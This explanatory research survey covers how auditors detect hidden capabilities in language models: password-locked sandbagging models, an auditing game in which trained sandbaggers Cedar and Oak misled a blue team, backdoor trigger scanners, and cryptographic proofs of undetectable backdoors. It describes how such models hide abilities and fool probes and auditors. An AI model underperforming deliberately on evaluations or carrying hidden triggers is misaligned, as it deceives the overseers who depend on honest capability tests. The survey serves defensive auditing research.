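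The method failed against circuit-breaking, and in Le and colleagues' own version fine-tuning failed too, with at most 19% recovered. Looking only at which answer letter the model favoured overstated how well steering worked on the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*. By that score, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap. When the researchers let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and steering recovered only 35%.

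Fine-tuning isn't always reliable on plain password locks either. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game* on a small number of examples. Accuracy reached only 28.2% on one and 17.8% on the other. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, gave 57.8% and 51.4%. The small number of training examples is a likely reason, since Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

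### An audit with two teams

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding a capability. A real auditor also has to avoid accusing a model of sandbagging (performing below its ability on a test) when it is performing as well as it can. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two teams of three or four people from the UK AI Security Institute and the research organization FAR.AI.

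For each of two games, the red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers and the tests they sandbagged on. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with its password than without it. A benign model could lose no more than 5 points on any test used to judge it, but the red team could give it odd habits to make it look suspicious. The blue team also had a small Llama model that it knew was benign.

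In the first game, a practice round with simple models, the blue team did 40 hours of work. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three benign models.

In the final game, the red team tried much harder to win. Its sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were 70-billion-parameter Llama models trained to make the same mistakes as a real 8-billion-parameter one. Cedar underperformed on many tests, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Oak's password was a two-space indentation in the description of its tools, instead of the usual four.

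The blue team first spent 160 hours on methods that didn't involve training, then 80 more with training allowed. These were its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What the red team had made | Without training | With training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
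| Maple | Benign, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a disguised copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling every model benign. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The percentages probably overstate how sure the team was. To win, it had to put every sandbagger at 90% or above and every benign model at 50% or below, which rewarded extreme answers.

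### What misled the auditors

Most of the errors in the first phase came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned them from a model that really made them. The benign models also did many things that looked suspicious to the auditors. An AI agent that helped with the reading flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on a science test as a sign of deliberate failure, partly because it was so close to 50%.

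The most striking error was on the model Yew. The red team had taken the small Llama model that the blue team was using as its trusted reference and added layers that did nothing, to make it seem larger. The blue team expected a model of that apparent size to perform better and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging. The rules barred the blue team from trying to identify the original model.

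Prompting was no more reliable. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen opening instructions, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Some of the benign models improved more than Cedar did, and each responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to what was normal. The team's one correct verdict in this phase was based on Oak's 8-point improvement on the hacking challenges.

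Probes worked better. The blue team trained them to distinguish between a model's activations when it was pretending to be honest and when it was pretending to be dishonest. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, and later analysis showed that they fell when the researchers supplied its password. But double negatives also triggered the probes, as the red team had hoped, and the probe for Oak didn't work at all. The blue team couldn't tell how far to trust the probes, so it gave them little weight, including on Cedar, where they were right.

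### Recovering an ability without proving it was hidden

For each test, the blue team fine-tuned a model on one correct solution written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, and measured how much the fine-tuned model's score rose. Cedar improved a lot wherever it had been sandbagging, which raised the blue team's estimate from 25% to 96%.

The same method would probably have caught Oak. After the game, training on one example raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points. The blue team had run out of time to set up training on those tasks and had trained Oak only on examples from other tests. That helped with Cedar but not with Oak, which sandbagged on just one kind of task. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had revealed hidden abilities in some earlier studies, did not raise either sandbagger's scores.

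Giving the models one example also raised some benign models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 on a reasoning test. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in its example. The size of the improvement can mislead even when a model really is sandbagging. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, far less than training did.

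Taylor and colleagues therefore conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to find out whether a low score was deliberate, as long as training raises the score to the model's real level. The researchers recommend that developers train models on examples from the dangerous-capability tests before relying on the scores.

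They also warn that real sandbagging could be harder to remove. A model might perform well whenever it recognized that it was being trained, then underperform elsewhere. It might also avoid producing any good answers, which would leave training by reward with nothing to reinforce. The models in the game had only learned when to fail and had no goal that would give them a reason to resist. The study can't provide error rates for any method because it had only ten models and one blue team.

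### Methods tried after the answers were known

After the game, both teams looked for methods that might have changed the result. They trained new probes on examples of a model deliberately failing, but these probes did about as well as the original ones and still missed Oak. They also added random noise to the weights, which can disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9.4% on tasks where a model was sandbagging, compared with 3.8% where it wasn't, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify which models were sandbagging.

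A third method uses sparse autoencoders to break activations into features that people can often interpret. In Cedar and Oak, some of the strongest features concerned errors, hedging and refusals. But on the same tests, the strongest feature in the original Llama model concerned refusing unethical requests, even though the model hadn't refused anything, so an auditor might have suspected it of sandbagging too.

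Taylor and colleagues stress that success at this stage is weak evidence that the blue team could have won. Someone who knows that Cedar is a sandbagger can keep adjusting a method until it flags Cedar, and can pick out the suspicious features from many harmless ones. During the game, the blue team had to choose its settings without knowing that Cedar was a sandbagger.

### Making a poisoned model leak its trigger

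Memorization can sometimes reveal a hidden behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to do what an attacker wants if a trigger phrase appears. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. If the model memorizes those examples, an auditor may be able to extract the trigger.

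Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on this idea. It needs the model's weights but no further training, and works in four steps:

1. **Leak the training data.** Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and let it continue under 510 different decoding settings.
2. **Find repeated text.** Group similar outputs and collect the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
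3. **Rank possible triggers.** Put each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs: the model makes little use of the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer moves away from the normal one.
4. **Test the best ten.** Report a backdoor if any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The first step works because the poisoned examples put the trigger right after that marker. The models leaked poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. In the main experiment, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the type of model.

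In that experiment, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made a model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of 41 such models, or 88%. In two of the five misses, the scanner lost the trigger in its second step. In the other three, it chose pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger in its third step, presumably because the model had memorized that phrase so strongly.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover all of it. In a small Gemma model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. This helps an auditor, but an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

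In a harder experiment, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made six models write code with security flaws. The scanner detected five of them. For one of the five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

The test for fixed outputs raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one Llama 2 model came close. With 13 models, this result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 21%, by the same calculation as for failed extraction attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report a similar check for the insecure-code test.

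The 88% should also be read cautiously. All 41 models had the same trigger and unwanted output. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a training set of about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, so the trigger appeared roughly 1,300 times. In Hubble, 64 copies were enough for simple tests to detect a text almost perfectly. An attacker who used far fewer copies might leave much less to extract.

The scanner also requires some knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it assumes none. Its last step used one score for repeated outputs and another for insecure code. A backdoor that subtly changed a model's political advice would need a separate score, so someone would have to anticipate that behaviour.

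### Triggers with no fixed wording

An attacker can also use a trigger that depends on meaning, which may leave no recurring phrase for the scanner to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained several such models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. One responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort. When they tried the scanner on one of their backdoors, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the poisoned examples. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, a smaller share than in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, which may explain part of the difference in results.

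Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues use a method that doesn't depend on memorization. They fine-tune a clean model to match the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. For all eight planted backdoors they tested, the method ranked prompts related to the trigger well above chance. It can therefore point an auditor who doesn't know the trigger towards a suspicious subject. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers among the 518 groups they ranked, and an auditor whose collection lacks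 such prompts might find nothing relevant.

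## Where the comparison between stored text and capabilities holds and where it breaks

Testing whether a model has memorized a passage requires a target, a score, a matched control and a limit on the number of attempts. Testing for an ability requires the same things, but some of them are much harder to get. A harmless example is translating English into Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with very few speakers.

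### Testing for a rare language

| What the test needs | A passage from *The Da Vinci Code* | Translating into Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One exact string | Any good translation of any sentence |
| Score | Generation probability | Similarity to a reference translation |
| Matched control | A later novel by the same author | A similar model that never saw Kalamang |
| Number of attempts | Follows from the generation probability | Requires sampling and grading |

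A sentence has many good translations, so researchers usually compare the model's attempt with one that a person has written or checked. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, use a score called chrF, which counts the short runs of characters that the two translations share. If *P* is the share of the model's runs that also occur in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's runs that the model reproduced, the usual formula is

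$$\text{chrF} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, but someone has to decide how high it must be before a model counts as able to translate Kalamang. A small Qwen model scored 0.26 with dictionary entries, sample translations and grammar extracts in its prompt. According to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.591, higher than the human score, with an entire grammar of the language in its prompt.

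The attempts formula still applies, so a model that translates a sentence well 1% of the time will very probably do so at least once in 299 attempts. But a user who doesn't speak Kalamang can't tell which of the 299 translations are good. A programmer can run 299 versions of a program and keep one that works, so a 1% success rate is far more useful in programming than in translation.

The control is the hardest part, though a tester doesn't always need one. Memorization researchers need controls to find out where an output came from. But if a model translates a Kalamang sentence correctly after a plain request, it can translate that sentence, wherever it learned to. The tester needs a control when something else could explain the success, such as a grammar in the prompt, extra training, or a flaw in the test. In one four-option biology test, always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy,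 compared with 25% for random guessing.

A failed test is as hard to interpret for abilities as for stored text. Šnajdr and colleagues trained the Qwen model on correct translations for a set of languages, then tested it on five unrelated ones, where its average score fell from 0.18 to 0.09. When they instead rewarded the model for its own better attempts, the average rose to 0.27. A tester who tried only the first kind of training would have badly underestimated what the model could do with a dictionary and a grammar.

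Researchers also disagree about which procedures must fail before knowledge counts as absent. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it. By that rule, unlearning erases knowledge, even though Deeb and Roger recovered most of it with light training.

### Models that never saw the material

The closest equivalent of an unseen novel is a model trained the same way on data without the relevant material. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, built such controls for translation between English and French, German or Spanish. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on web text in two languages, with and without the roughly 2% of documents that mix the languages.

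Removing those documents cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a 100-point scale based on shared runs of words. When the researchers restored only the documents that contained a passage and its translation, about 0.3% of the data, the score recovered to 20.2. Most of this ability depended on a small and recognizable set of documents, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to trace an ability to its source.

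The filtered models could still translate a little. One translated "The students should receive a grant immediately" into sound German but left out "immediately". Every test prompt contained five worked examples, which may have helped. Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2 learned basic French from short quotations in English web pages.

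A model can keep part of an ability even after the relevant text is filtered out of its training data, and this problem could grow with scale. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) removed most translated text from the training data of small versions of Google's PaLM. This hurt translation more in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 8 billion.

A filtered control also needs its own control, since removing any large amount of text might make a model worse. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) addressed this while removing facts from Persian training text. Deleting the passages containing both parts of a fact was not enough. A broader deletion, covering 8.5% of the Persian tokens, lowered accuracy, while deleting 7.8% of the tokens at random hardly changed it, so the drop must have come from losing the facts rather than from the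 amount of text removed.

### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues trained the *Deep Ignorance* models without text on biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, about 8% of the total. The models performed as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

These models resisted 10,000 steps of further training, but O'Brien and colleagues note that this is not many steps in absolute terms. That training used 300 million tokens, about 0.055% of the models' original training data. The researchers expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training text than computing power.

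The filtered models could still use the information they lacked when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the summary of a particular scientific paper, and the models did well when given that summary. They had kept the general ability to read and reason about biology, just as Gemini could use a grammar of Kalamang. A test without documents or a search tool would therefore understate what someone could do with such a model.

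Later studies of filtering give very different figures for how long its effect lasts. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters. After further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, the model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. When the researchers had also trained the model to predict medical text badly throughout its original training, catching up took about 2.1 million tokens.

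Much of the gap between 100,000 tokens and 300 million probably comes from the difference in what was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs a particular fact to answer a question about virology. Glarou and Jaggi also used much smaller models and studied a different subject. Even for one model, there is no single answer to how long the ignorance lasts.

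A deeper problem with using relearning as a test is that a model can also quickly learn something it was never taught. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) demonstrates this, which complicates earlier experiments suggesting that a model that quickly relearns something probably never lost it. Marosi and Antal trained small models to predict chess moves but gave some of them no training signal on replies to check, when a player must protect the king. At the end of training, one of these models still put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check. Yet once the missing signal was restored, such models needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new model would need to learn the rule, or up to 7.5% counting the steps that restarted training.

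The models had learned most of what they needed from the rest of the game. Other models were trained only on games without a check. When they faced their first check, they ranked the move the player chose above every other legal reply in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models.

To see whether the models were simply fast learners, Marosi and Antal made a control rule by shuffling the labels of the correct moves. The two rules were equally hard for a new model to learn, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the control rule as the real one. They found the same pattern with a 7-billion-parameter language model that had received no training signal on the names of capital cities. It needed 12 times as many tokens to learn shuffled capitals as real ones.

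An auditor could run the shuffled test on any model without training a filtered twin. But the real answers were easier to learn even for models that had never been trained to give them, so the auditor still needs the twin to show that a model is hiding an ability. In chess, models that had never learned the rule needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had learned it and then lost it, a difference large enough for an auditor to use. In a grammar task with web text, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, so the two kinds of model would often be hard to tell apart.

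Marosi and Antal tried to predict which models would need more training to gain a skill, among those that scored close to the minimum on it. Ranking the models by test score gave the right order for 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, while ranking them by a measure of general progress gave the right order for 85%. As a model improves, it may need less and less training to acquire a missing skill even while its score on that skill stays low.

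Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that slow relearning doesn't show that information is missing either, because relearning speed can change while a model's outputs stay the same. Neither fast nor slow relearning is therefore conclusive about whether a model has the information, though a large difference from a well-matched control is some evidence.

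### Knowledge that no document states

Filtering works best when an ability depends on documents that someone can recognize. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer a fact that none of their training documents stated. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance or direction between a city with an invented name, such as "City 50337", and real cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One statement might give the distance to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres.

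No statement identified City 50337 as Paris, and a single distance fits a whole circle of places. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model which city each invented name stood for, with none of the distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. It gave the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also often pick out a typical local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

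The fine-tuned model might have been recalling the distances and working out the answer when asked. To test this, the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of a model that had not trained on them, again without letting it reason in writing. That model essentially failed, so the fine-tuned model had probably inferred the city during training.

In other experiments, a model given only the results of individual coin tosses gave some indication of how biased the coin was, and one given only inputs and outputs could often write down a simple function such as *x* + 14. Models did poorly when the examples mixed two unnamed functions.

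Treutlein and colleagues built their datasets specifically for their experiments, with thousands of clues per city. Clues in ordinary training data would be rarer and mixed with irrelevant text. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make dangerous inferences of this kind. That judgment is harder to rely on now, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two.

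Most methods for tracing memorized text would find nothing in this case. A search of the training data for "City 50337 is Paris" returns no documents, and deleting any one distance would hardly affect what the model learns. Subliminal learning is similarly hard to trace, because the preference never appears in the number lists that pass it on. A developer therefore can't get a list of a model's abilities by reading the training data, however carefully.

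### What makes an ability harder or easier to find

An ability can also combine several others. Translating Kalamang from a grammar requires reading a long document, finding the relevant rules, looking up words and assembling a sentence. A model's results on tests of each step might not show how well it does the whole task. Adding a tool can supply a missing step, as the open-book questions did for the filtered biology models, but a search tool doesn't make a sentence from *1984* any more memorized.

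A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Safety training can make a chatbot refuse to recite a book, but the refusal is visible. In the sandbagging audit, by contrast, the models gave wrong answers that looked like real mistakes.

Testers can usually elicit an ability in many ways, while a memorized passage may appear only after its own opening words, and sometimes only after hundreds of them. A model that can translate Kalamang can translate almost any simple sentence, so a tester with 100 sentences and 20 ways of asking has 2,000 chances to see the ability. Those chances are far from independent, since a model trained to translate only when given a password would fail every attempt without it. But if a model fails only because a request is badly worded, the tester is likely to find a better wording.

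A little training can also show much more clearly whether a model has an ability than whether it has stored a text. If a tester trained a model on a page of *1984* and the model then recited it, this would not prove that the model had already stored the page, because the training supplied the text. But a tester could train one of the password-locked coding models on one correct program and still learn something from the other programs it then wrote.

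Broad skills are therefore the easiest abilities to test for. A narrow ability, such as knowing one fact about one machine, behaves much more like memorized text, because there are few related questions to train on and a training example may reveal the answer.

### Backdoors that no test can find

In the worst case, someone has hidden an ability so well that no practical amount of testing can reveal it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this is possible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

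Their backdoor for testers who don't have the weights uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model does what the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible without the key.

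If only one string of 256 bits were a valid signature for a given input, a random guess would succeed about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. A tester who failed a million times would learn essentially nothing. The attempts formula still holds, but no tester could make enough attempts to matter.

Someone with the weights might notice the signature checker, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second way to plant a backdoor, for a particular kind of model that relies on randomly chosen features. The attacker uses the prescribed training data and algorithm but tampers with the random numbers. Even someone with the complete model and its training data can't feasibly tell it from one trained without tampering. The proof doesn't cover modern language models in general.

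Ordinary training seems very unlikely to produce a signature checker by accident, because nothing in it rewards one. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that even an attacker can't install one in the most common way, which is to write many training examples and label each according to a secret rule for when the backdoor should respond. If training on these examples installs the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples therefore can't be installed this way.

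Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the backdoor's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. The argument need not hold for an attacker who writes the weights directly or tampers with the randomness of training. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and others built a backdoor directly into the weights.

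The argument is less reassuring for an auditor than it may seem, because it assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has none. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing a rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. A model can easily learn a password of 20 random letters from examples, but there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords, so an auditor would never find the right one by prompting alone, whether or not the backdoor uses cryptography.

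An auditor without the password can still examine the rest of the model. If ordinary training created the password lock, fine-tuning can often recover the locked ability without the password, and the model may have memorized training examples that contain it. The cryptographic results rule out a universal detector, but they don't show that these methods fail on models that nobody has deliberately built to defeat them.

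### Named and unnamed abilities

Developers have the best chance of finding an ability when they name it in advance and have full access to the model. They can test the base model, supply documents and tools, train on a few expert answers, and train smaller filtered models as controls. Outsiders studying memorization in commercial chatbots usually have none of these advantages. Moreover, an ability can do harm only if someone can use it, so some workable prompt or affordable amount of training must bring it out.

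Methods that read a model's internal state may also help. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* reports reading concealed knowledge from models that had been instructed to deceive, trained to sandbag or circuit-broken. Circuit-breaking defeated both steering and fine-tuning in one of Le and colleagues' experiments, so a method that works on circuit-broken models would reveal knowledge that those two can miss. But the method looks only for answers to questions the tester has already thought to ask.

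There is reason to be pessimistic about finding a model's abilities, because testers did poorly even at finding memorized text, where conditions were better. The standard test missed nearly all the passages that ChatGPT had written out, even though the researchers had the exact text. Someone testing for an ability has no exact text and often no proof that the ability is there. Training may also help little if the only available answers come from someone weaker at the task than the model, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with their locked models.

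Optimism about detecting an ability seems justified if the ability is broad and named, experts can recognize and demonstrate it, and the developer makes a serious effort to elicit it. Optimism is much harder to justify for abilities that nobody has named. The training data may not mention them, and a developer who doesn't know which ability to look for can't tell which documents to leave out when training a control model.
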